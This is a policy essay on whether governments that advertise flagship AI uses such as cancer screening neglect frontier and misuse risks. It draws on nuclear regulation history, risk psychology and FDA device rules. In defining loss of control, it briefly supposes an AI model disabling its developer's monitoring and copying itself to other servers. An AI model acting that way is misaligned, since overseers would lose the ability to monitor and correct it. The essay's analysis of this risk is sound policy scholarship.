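# Flagship AI applications and the risks governments choose to regulate

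## Flagship applications, kinds of AI risk, and what it means to underweight one

Artificial intelligence became a subject of national policy in its own right around 2016, when governments began to publish AI strategies. By early 2020 at least 50 countries, counting the European Union as one, had a strategy or were writing one. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found three themes in these documents: AI as a revolution, AI as a contest between countries, and AI as something whose benefits and risks the state must balance. The benefits tend to be specific, such as treating chronic disease, cutting road deaths or fighting climate change. The risks are more varied, and no government attends to all of them equally. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether the benefits a government advertises affect which risks it ends up regulating. They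 also use the same terms to mean different things, so this section begins with definitions.

### What a flagship application does for a government

A flagship application is a use of AI that a government presents as the reason to invest in AI. Cancer screening, climate modelling and tutoring are the usual examples. A program that reads mammograms becomes a flagship when a minister cites it in a budget speech, not because of anything in the software. The flagship narrative is the repeated public argument that AI deserves support because of its flagship applications. This argument uses the benefits of particular applications to justify support for AI as a whole. The mammogram program may be a narrow tool trained on one type of image, while the money and goodwill may go to chips, data centres and general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task.

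The narrative justifies a budget, because a finance ministry can weigh earlier tumour detection more easily than "AI capability". It wins consent from people who may dislike automated decisions in general but want shorter hospital queues. It also attracts partners, since hospitals, firms and foreign governments can see what they would be joining. Ulnicane and colleagues draw on Harro van Lente and other scholars of emerging technology, who hold that shared expectations give a project legitimacy, which attracts funding and participants. On this account, expectations can have effects even if they are inaccurate or pessimistic, and a warning of catastrophe can also set agendas and raise money. The evidence comes from strategy documents, which show what governments argue but not how much funding they secured by arguing it.

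Even documents about AI risk can promote AI's benefits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses the risks of the most capable AI systems with guidance from over 100 experts. In a foreword to the report, Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, speaks of transformed economies, revitalised public services and faster science, and presents a shared understanding of risk as a way to build trust and speed adoption.

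The race narrative justifies the same spending differently, on the grounds that a country must lead in AI before its rivals do. Russia's president put it bluntly in 2017, saying that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world". The two narratives often appear in the same speech, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one influenced a policy.

### Three kinds of risk, and where they run together

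Application risk is harm from AI used as intended in a particular setting. For example, a screening program might miss tumours in patients unlike those in its training data, or a grading program might score an exam unfairly. Misuse risk is harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage, such as a fraudster who clones a voice to get a bank transfer approved. Frontier risk is large-scale harm that arises from the abilities of the most capable models. It includes severe misuse and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. For example, a model might disable its developer's monitoring and keep running on other servers.

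Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, divide AI risks more finely, into six kinds of harm: disinformation, bias, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. They warn that one practice can fall under several headings. Algorithmic pricing, for example, can invade privacy, raise prices and discriminate all at once. The threefold division also has gaps. Mass unemployment caused by AI that works as intended doesn't fit comfortably into any of the three categories.

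The overlaps matter more than the gaps because some of them involve the flagship applications themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up vaccine work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the abilities that help a scientist analyse and engineer biological systems could also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Its clearest example is from chemistry, where researchers took a generative model built for drug discovery, reversed its objective so that it favoured toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

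Developers can try to keep dangerous capabilities out of a model. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Another team then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants. Identifying these variants is still some way from making a weapon. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has validated an AI-designed new human pathogen in the laboratory, and controlled experiments suggest that a lack of hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier.

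Education has a milder version of the same problem. Leicht observes in *AI Is Not A Product* that a system that tutors children well may also help dangerous criminals, since both uses draw on general knowledge and skill at explaining. A government that restricts the harmful ability may therefore weaken its own flagship application, a trade-off Curl and Rozenshtein also note.

Application risk can also overlap with frontier risk. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control would require an AI system to have sufficient ability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives it access and opportunity. That setting depends partly on decisions about applications. Whoever connects an AI agent to a power grid or a payments network, and decides what it may do there without approval, helps determine how bad a failure could be.

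### What a government can do about a risk

Governments have several instruments, which differ in force and speed. A statute binds companies and courts but can take a long time to pass. One of the US federal measures examined in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) took 664 days to go from proposal to enactment. An executive order is quicker, but a later president can revoke it. In an order of June 2026, the US government asked companies to give it up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). A standard describes good technical practice, such as how to test a system, and usually has no legal force until a law or contract refers to it. A testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examines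 models, but other bodies must act on its findings. Under a voluntary agreement, companies promise to do something that no law requires.

These differences make it harder to measure how seriously a government takes a risk. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, so a researcher counting published documents then would have missed it.

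Rules also differ in what triggers them. Use-based rules apply because of what an AI system is used for, such as marking exams or sorting job applications, while model-based rules apply because of the model's own abilities, training scale or general purpose. The best-known model-based trigger is in EU law. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the law as presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train it.

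Supporters of use-based rules say that harm depends on setting. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much damage as a large one. Supporters of model-based rules reply that some dangers enter during training and cannot be addressed by rules about use. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a pitch to Britain's Labour party, argues by analogy that if engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing, the state would regulate its design as well as its use.

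Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize both use-based rules and training thresholds. They argue that use-based rules apply too broadly, and that a 2025 Texas bill on automated decisions might require a small business to write an impact assessment before it posts a job advertisement on social media. Training thresholds miss models that gain ability in other ways. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly too small to trigger the threshold then under discussion in California. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead, with a trigger such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

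Use-based rules suit application risk because governments can make a hospital or a school comply. Rules on models or their developers are better suited to loss of control. Misuse is hard to address with either. Fraud, for example, is already a crime, and fraudsters won't comply with requirements such as impact assessments, so much of the work of preventing it falls on whoever supplies the model. But suppliers have little control once they have released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. A government that writes all its rules for institutions such as hospitals and schools can therefore regulate a great deal of AI and still do little about misuse.

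### Underweighted compared with what?

Underweighting a risk means giving it less regulatory attention than it deserves by a stated benchmark. People often call a risk underweighted without stating the benchmark, which leaves the claim without a definite meaning. At least four benchmarks are in use.

Expert judgement is the most flexible, since experts can rate harms that have not happened yet. Hung and colleagues offer a worked case. They took 684 US federal AI documents and compared them with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy was to each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each pairing of sector and risk they computed

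divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share,

where the share is the proportion of documents on that risk that also mention that sector. A sector with a rating of 5 that appeared in a fifth of the documents would score 0.8. Finance is roughly in that position on fraud: experts consider it extremely vulnerable, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention it. The authors are careful about what this means. Vulnerability and document share are different quantities, most pairings come out positive by construction, and only the ranking of sectors carries information. Their collection also leaves out most general laws, and banks live under a great many of those. Expert opinion has a further weakness on frontier risk, where, as Bengio and colleagues report, estimates of the likelihood of losing control vary greatly.

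A second benchmark, and the hardest for a government to dismiss, is its own stated priorities. For example, countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration agreed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, so one can check what each has done about those risks since. But this benchmark only tests consistency. It can't show that a government underweights a risk it has never mentioned, and if the flagship narrative shaped the stated priorities, the benchmark will be biased in the same way.

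One can also compare countries. If several comparable states have binding rules on a danger and one has none, that state owes at least an explanation. But agreement among countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments copy each other. Ulnicane and colleagues note that the European Commission reviewed the strategies of six other powers while it prepared its own AI policy.

Judging risks by the harm they have already caused relies on real events, but it favours familiar risks and helps little with a rare catastrophe, where the first data point would be the disaster. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", because officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The record of past harm is also patchy. Even for AI-assisted scams, which certainly happen, systematic data on how common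 and how serious they are remain limited.

A hypothetical country shows how much the four benchmarks can differ. Suppose its government promotes AI through a national cancer-screening programme, and its regulator has 100 staff working on three risks. Suppose also that each benchmark can be used to recommend how to divide those staff among the risks, which is a generous assumption.

| | Missed diagnoses | Voice-cloning fraud | Pathogen design |
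|---|---|---|---|
| Actual staff | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Expert judgement | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Government's stated priorities | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Average of similar countries | 68 | 26 | 6 |
| Recorded harm last year | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The regulator in the example badly underweights pathogen design if the benchmark is expert judgement. It underweights missed diagnoses if the benchmark is the government's own strategy, which promised that patients would come first, and fraud, by a wide margin, if the benchmark is recorded harm. Compared with those of similar countries, its priorities look broadly sound. The people who rely on these benchmarks all have their facts right, but they disagree about whether regulators should be guided by expert foresight, the government's promises, other countries' practice or the harm victims have suffered.

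Even if everyone accepted the experts' column, it would not follow that the screening programme caused the shortfall. That is a further claim, known as crowding out, that attention to one subject reduces attention to another. The regulator might have five people on pathogens because it could hire only five. Jack Stilgoe, whom Ulnicane and colleagues quote, makes a crowding-out claim about money, that too much hope invested in new technology means too little spent on public health, infrastructure and maintenance. A fixed budget makes that plausible. The same may not be true of regulatory attention, since a scandal in one area can bring staff and powers that a regulator then uses in others.

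### Three accounts of where attention goes

Of the theories of public attention from political science and sociology, framing is the most closely tied to words. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, and that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A cancer-screening frame might do all four: tumours go undetected, radiologists are scarce, delays kill patients, so AI should be funded. This frame leaves out the risk that AI could be used to design pathogens, and Entman holds that omissions can matter as much as inclusions. His best-known illustration is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. The certain option was preferred by 72% when it was described as 200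 people saved, and by 22% when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Entman adds that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody.

Agenda-setting research studies how some problems get governments' attention while others wait. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, often briefly. A focusing event, which suddenly and visibly pushes a problem up the political agenda, can bring these together. Ulnicane and colleagues cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of social media data to influence voters, as a focusing event that added urgency to calls for AI regulation. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), argued that because attention is scarce,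 policy on most subjects barely changes for years, then shifts abruptly when the issue's public image changes or a new institution takes it up. On their view, a flagship narrative would help preserve a favourable image of AI, and an incident could damage it.

Sociotechnical imaginaries work on a longer timescale. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term for collectively held, "institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that a society expects science and technology to deliver. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) apply the idea to AI risk. They compare one manifesto each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster development and people concerned with present injustice, and argue that each narrows the range of policies its readers will consider. Their comparison of three texts cannot show that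 any law changed as a result. They also cite a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a resulting lock-in, in which a state that has spent heavily on its vision finds it harder to revise because it needs returns on its investments and has promises to fulfil.

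## The case that flagship narratives crowd out frontier and misuse risks

Lock-in, where it happens, would explain why a government sticks to its vision of AI. It wouldn't explain why the vision should make that government careless about engineered pathogens or about models that slip out of control. The claim that it does rests on a longer argument, with four premises:

1. Governments win support for AI by advertising its best uses.
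2. Stories about a technology's benefits lower the risk that people see in it, and stories move lawmakers.
3. The bodies that promote AI also help to write its rules.
4. Regulators can attend to only so much, so risks that play no part in the advertised uses lose their place.

Therefore, frontier and misuse risks receive less regulatory attention than they would have if governments had made the case for AI some other way.

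The conclusion compares the actual world with a hypothetical one and does not rely on any of the benchmarks for underweighting. Someone who considers AI-designed pathogens a remote worry could therefore accept every premise and welcome the result. The argument also concerns a tendency, so it would take many exceptions to refute it, such as governments that advertised cancer screening and still watched frontier models closely.

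### Governments win support for AI by advertising its best uses

Strategy documents offer plenty of support for this case. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, examined 49 of them, issued between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks in the European Union and the United States. She looked at whether they presented AI as a means to economic growth and competitiveness or as a way to address societal challenges such as disease, poverty and climate change, and found both, often side by side. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, expected AI to be central to the UN's development goals. Britain's industrial strategy went further and listed AI itself as a "Grand Challenge", alongside an ageing society and clean growth.

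Ulnicane objects that the documents treat AI as a simple technical fix for problems that have complex causes and disputed definitions. She quotes David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that a government can expect success if it asks engineers for a powerful explosive or a moon landing, but not if it asks them to get food to the poor, because that depends on how people and societies behave. If he was right, governments advertise AI most confidently where its success is least assured. A few of the documents were more careful and recommended studying AI's weaknesses in these roles as well as its strengths.

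Governments do talk this way, but one of Ulnicane's findings fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Where the documents treat regulation as a burden, they generally do so in the name of competitiveness, not health or climate. For example, she cites a concern from a House of Lords report that rules on AI could hold back British industry. The main exception is the European Commission, which presented Europe's rules as a competitive advantage. Scholars who want technology policy to serve societal challenges also tend to expect technology to do harm as well as good, whereas the growth account assumes that its effects are good. So if a narrative is keeping regulation weak, the race narrative is more likely to be responsible than the flagship one. The documents from those years can't settle the matter, because the two accounts appear together and Ulnicane found almost no discussion of whether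 they are compatible. She leaves to later research whether the rhetoric became policy.

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) draw on 14 strategy documents from the four countries to describe how they think lock-in comes about. Leaders first present AI as inevitable, then add that the outcome is still uncertain, which creates a need for leadership. They provide it through money, research centres and rules, which turn a vision into projects with staff and backers. By this point the politicians' reputations depend on results. Bareis and Katzenbach borrow from the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip the idea that an option becomes a promise, and the promise later works as a requirement.

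The account is plausible, but they did not follow any promise into later budgets or laws, and they write only that the process "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road". They note that strategies are open to radical reorientation when governments change, as happened in the United States after the 2016 election, which is a reason to doubt that the promises lock governments in. The effect also depends on what is promised. A minister who has promised earlier tumour detection has to deliver software and scanners to hospitals. She can do that without neglecting pathogens, unless it uses up money or staff that would otherwise have gone to them.

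The four countries also advertise different uses. France promised early detection of disease, help for areas short of doctors and zero-emission transport, which are close to typical flagship uses. Germany emphasized manufacturing, and the United States emphasized its workers and industries. China's 2017 plan advertised systems that would sense changes in group psychology to keep society stable, which a European regulator would class as an application risk. So if flagship uses do draw attention away from some risks, those risks will differ between countries.

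### Good news about a technology lowers the risk people see in it

The psychological half of the argument comes from research on hazards such as nuclear power and food additives. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) examines why people tend to see beneficial things as less risky. For example, people rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and low in risk, and food additives as the reverse. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Activities with great benefits may be dangerous or safe, but those with few benefits and great dangers are rare because governments tend to ban them. The proposed explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental short cut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from their general good or bad feeling about it.

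In their first experiment, 54 students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 hazards. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each item, which should have made them rely more on feeling. The correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

The second experiment comes closer to the effect of a flagship narrative. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student received one kind of passage throughout: high benefit, low benefit, high risk or low risk. The high-benefit passage on nuclear power, which an energy ministry might have written, described nearly unlimited supply, freedom from imported oil and national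 prosperity, and did not mention safety. Average risk ratings fell after the high-benefit passages for all three technologies, although readers who judged risk and benefit separately would have had no reason to change them. Information about risk also changed benefit ratings. After a passage on nuclear power's good safety record, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not discuss benefits.

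These averages include many people whose ratings did not change. Only half of the 657 passages changed the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Their results show how far each passage moved the rating that it did not address:

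| Passage | Rating it did not address | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

Good news about benefits lowered judged risk by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale, so this part of the second premise held up in a much larger test. The other results fit the argument less well. Bad news about risk lowered judged benefit by more than good news about benefit lowered judged risk. If the same held for AI, a vivid warning would reduce the flagship's perceived benefit more than the flagship would reduce perceived risk, though the comparison is rough because nobody matched the passages for strength. Telling people that a technology had few benefits also did not make them more afraid of it, so a government that played down AI's benefits would not necessarily make its citizens more watchful.

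Both teams acknowledge that they did not measure whether feelings caused the change, so other explanations are possible. For example, a reader who learns that nuclear power already supplies a substantial share of the country's electricity might reasonably infer that somebody has checked its safety. Efendic and colleagues also gave one group information on risk and benefit together, which is the situation most like a political debate, but they left that group out of the analysis because it offered no way to test the inverse relationship.

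A larger sample would not fix another problem, which is that participants gave a single rating for the risk of each technology as a whole. When that rating fell, so did concern about everything to do with the technology. The corresponding effect for AI would be less worry about both missed diagnoses and pathogen design, and their ranking might not change. But the fourth premise is about the ranking. For a cancer-screening story to push down frontier and misuse risks in particular, the good feeling would have to spread from screening to pathogen design without reducing concern about screening.

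No participant in these experiments read about X-rays and then judged the danger of nuclear weapons, so the experiments provide no evidence of such a spread. It might happen with AI, because a single word covers both the mammogram program and the frontier model. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues point out in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* that policy documents use AI as a broad umbrella term, and they cite an EU advisory committee that called it a "catch-all". This broad usage would help to explain the spread, but not why worry about the flagship itself should hold up even though the government has been praising it. The persistent worry needs another explanation, perhaps that hospitals already have regulators and pathogen-design software mostly does not.

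### Stories move lawmakers, but not only stories about benefits

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, studied a setting closer to lawmaking than students' ratings of natural gas. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and an upcoming webinar. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the organisation, and framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. They then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance.

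Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background message and stories raised it by 34%, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These increases are proportional, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the background message (an invented figure), about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The result surprised the researchers because policymakers and their advisers put so much weight on technical expertise in this field.

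One story in the experiment concerned growing competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe the other in their own account of the study, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. It concerned Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, a tool they were using for its intended purpose. Neither was a flagship narrative. Offices of both parties engaged as readily with the ethical messages as with the economic ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that stories win lawmakers' attention, but it gives no sign that stories praising AI have an advantage. A good story about someone using a cloned voice to empty a bank account might do just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

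Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, which suggests that stories matter most before an agenda has settled. AI policy also looked bipartisan at the time. Doubts about whether it would stay that way prompted a later study, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which includes a survey of 129 state legislators. A legislator's party may now matter more than any email.

These experiments provide no evidence about the content of laws. The students and online volunteers did not choose policies. The legislators clicked on links, but the study did not track what they later proposed, amended or voted for. Attention comes before legislation but doesn't determine its direction, since a member who attended the webinar might have come away wanting a grant for the local hospital or tighter rules on frontier models.

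Daniel Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, examines content more directly, because it analyses US federal policy documents and federal policymakers' public statements. He found that social and ethical questions received a good deal of attention, but that the treatment was partly superficial and that concern for innovation and geopolitical competition tended to absorb them. This is a subtler kind of crowding out, in which a strategy still discusses a risk but the risk loses its influence over decisions. However, this supports only half of the argument, because hospitals and schools played no special part in displacing the ethical concerns, and the finding does not single out frontier risk.

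### The promoters help to write the rules

Ulnicane and colleagues found that the documents from 2016 to 2018 give the state two jobs, to promote and facilitate AI and to guarantee that someone keeps the risks in check. The documents contain little about capture, a familiar danger of this arrangement in which the interests a body oversees come to steer it.

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the usual historical warning. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and instructed the Commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The Commission also continued to make weapons.

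The two duties came into conflict within two years. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental fast breeder reactor, the Fermi plant, on the shore of Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The Commission's own advisory committee on reactor safety reported that there was too little information to be confident the plant would be safe. The Commission at first kept the committee's letter confidential and granted a construction permit anyway in August 1956. Trade unions sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the Commission in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but no one was injured.

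In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Commission that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million so that companies would be willing to build reactors. A revision of the estimate in the mid-1960s pointed to worse consequences because reactors had grown, but it was not published until 1973. By then a federal appeals court had ruled that the Commission was making "a mockery" of the new environmental law, and some of the Commission's researchers had testified that they doubted the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating core. In 1974 Congress split the Commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency.

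This is one of the clearest cases of promotion putting pressure on regulation, but two facts weaken the inference from it. First, in little more than a decade utilities went from ordering reactors of about 200 megawatts to ordering ones five times as large, and an independent regulator might also have struggled to keep up. Second, separating promotion from regulation did not solve the problem. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 under the new regulator, and the presidential commission that investigated it concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the agency's work. Either the old habits survived the reorganisation, or combining the two duties was never the whole problem.

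The Commission played down accidents at power stations, the application risk of its own flagship. On the crowding-out argument, this risk should have received plenty of attention because it was central to the showcase. The Commission's record is good evidence that promoters go easy on what they promote, but weak evidence that they overlook other risks.

### Risks outside the showcase lose their place

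Nuclear weapons were the great misuse risk of atomic energy, which also had a flagship narrative. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower first described the destructive power of the American stockpile. He then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would use it in agriculture, medicine and electricity generation for "the power-starved areas of the world". A programme of exhibitions, training and research reactors followed. The initiative's method was much like that of a modern AI strategy that begins with cancer screening.

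The flagship narrative of peaceful atomic energy is a counterexample, because it helped to put misuse on the agenda. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Its statute gave it two aims: to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, and to ensure, so far as it could, that its help did not serve any military purpose. The second aim grew into safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to detect a country that diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, for small reactors, and extended them to large ones in the mid-1960s. From 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and in return it affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

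The agency also combined promotion with oversight, which had gone badly at the Atomic Energy Commission. The outcomes probably differed because of how oversight affected promotion. Strict safety rules delayed the reactors the Commission wanted built. For the international agency, inspection helped make the programme possible, because suppliers had reason to fear sending reactors abroad without it. Suppliers could also withhold the benefits from countries that refused safeguards.

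Atoms for Peace is a good but imperfect counterexample. The programme spread the knowledge and equipment that inspectors then had to monitor. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. Inside the United States, the flagship programme seems to have bred some complacency about misuse. Into the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission largely trusted companies to guard weapons-usable material on the grounds that it was too expensive to lose. The Commission became stricter after a Pennsylvania plant failed to account for a large quantity of enriched uranium in 1965.

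Hiroshima came eight years before Eisenhower's speech, so no exhibition of medical isotopes could have made audiences forget the bomb, and fear of it was a large part of why he gave the speech. No comparable event preceded AI's flagship narratives. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, and suppliers can refuse to ship it, but a government that gives its hospitals a diagnostic program gains no control over someone else who downloads a model. A defender of the crowding-out argument could fairly argue that nuclear safeguards show what happens when a misuse risk is already well known and the materials it requires are scarce, and that the international AI summits, whose agenda moved from frontier safety towards applications, look more like the ordinary case.

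Even so, the counterexample means the fourth premise has to change. Advertising a technology's benefits doesn't by itself crowd out concern about its dangers. At most, it does so where the danger is not yet vivid and the promoter has nothing to bargain with. Those conditions may well hold for frontier AI, but that would have to be shown separately.

### What evidence would refute the argument

A government that heavily promotes AI in hospitals but has few rules on frontier models is consistent with the argument. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that hospitals are easy to regulate and frontier models are not. Evidence against the argument has to come from cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes.

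An experiment could test the psychology by combining the two designs described above. Researchers would randomly assign officials or legislators to read an account of AI cancer screening, an equally long account of rivalry with China, or a neutral text. Participants would then divide 100 regulatory staff among missed diagnoses, voice-cloning fraud and pathogen design. If those who read about screening gave fraud and pathogens as many staff as the neutral group did, the claim that flagship stories shift priorities in the short run would have little support. If the shares for fraud and pathogens fell as much among those who read about China as among those who read about screening, the cause would be promotion in general rather than showcase uses. Researchers could also check whether total demand for regulation fell while the proportions stayed the same, as the work of Finucane and colleagues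 suggests it would. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have already used survey experiments to test the converse claim, that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, and found that they don't.

A drop in the share of rules that cover misuse does not by itself show crowding out. Suppose a government has 20 rules on AI in hospitals and schools and 5 on misuse, and a few years later, after a flagship campaign, it has 80 and 8. The share for misuse has dropped from 20% to about 9%, but the number of misuse rules has risen, and the campaign may have had no effect on that number. Crowding out means that there would have been more than 8 misuse rules without the campaign. Nobody can tell whether that is true from the documents of a single government, or from a set such as the reports of US state AI committees, without some comparison.

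Testing this argument would require comparing governments that are alike in wealth, AI industry size and rivalry with other powers, but that differ in how heavily they advertise flagship applications. It would seriously weaken the argument if the heavy advertisers adopted as many binding rules on frontier models and misuse as the others, and just as early. It would weaken it further if a government's attention to frontier risk usually rose in the years when its flagship spending rose, since both would then look like products of a general interest in AI. If governments tended to drop frontier rules before their showcase campaigns began, the campaigns can't have been the cause.

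The third premise can be tested the same way. In some governments one ministry both funds AI and drafts the rules for it, while in others an independent body drafts them. If governments with an independent body were no quicker to act on frontier and misuse risks, the history of the Atomic Energy Commission would be a poor guide to AI.

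## The case that flagship sectors attract regulation to themselves

Few countries have a regulator for AI as such, but most have one for medical devices, a board that licenses doctors, and some authority over schools and exams. The sector-attraction argument holds that a flagship application is therefore more likely to attract rules to itself than to shield AI from them. A minister who promises AI in hospitals is promoting its use in one of the most closely supervised parts of the economy. If a program there misses a tumour, the patient can complain, sue or testify to a legislative committee, and officials already have the job of responding. Nobody can yet do the same about a model that might one day help to design a pathogen. On this view, frontier risk has few rules because no existing institution was responsible for it, and it would have just as few if ministers had never promoted AI for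 cancer screening.

Part of the argument is that people sympathize more with victims they can identify. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will give money to save one sick child they can picture but resist a tax that would prevent many anonymous deaths. In experiments on charitable giving this effect is small (a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the correlation at about 0.05), so sympathy probably doesn't explain much. The better explanation is that identifiable victims can act. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had predicted, and lowered nearly 40% of them. Students knew which university place they had lost and protested, and the government abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them. The case doesn't fit the argument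 perfectly, since the regulator had built the faulty system itself.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, with some exceptions, regardless of the technique it uses. A company can take one of three routes to market. In the most common, the 510(k), the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of devices with low to moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, often from trials.

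*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounted for 1,230. The list starts in 1995, and about 40 devices were on it before 2016, when governments began to publish AI strategies. The flagship narrative therefore didn't attract these rules, which were already decades old, and at most it increased the number of products going through them.

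A sector can also have a regulator that doesn't demand much. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device cleared by early December 2025, using a slightly different count from Mesko's. Only 34 devices had links to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Companies may have tested the others for accuracy on stored images, which is a reasonable test of whether software finds tumours but a poor test of whether patients live longer.

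In January 2026 the FDA reduced the range of digital health products it reviews. Congress had already exempted software that advises clinicians if it does not analyse medical images or similar signals, works with medical information, makes recommendations to a health professional, and lets that professional check the basis for them. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe how the FDA interprets these conditions more loosely in new guidance. For example, it will not require review of a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will still require review if the program predicts an event within the next 24 hours or relies on genetic data of unproven relevance. A companion document allows wearable devices to estimate blood pressure as "wellness" products if they make no medical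 claims, although the FDA had earlier sent the company WHOOP a warning letter over such a feature. The agency sought no public comment on either document. On the same day, according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

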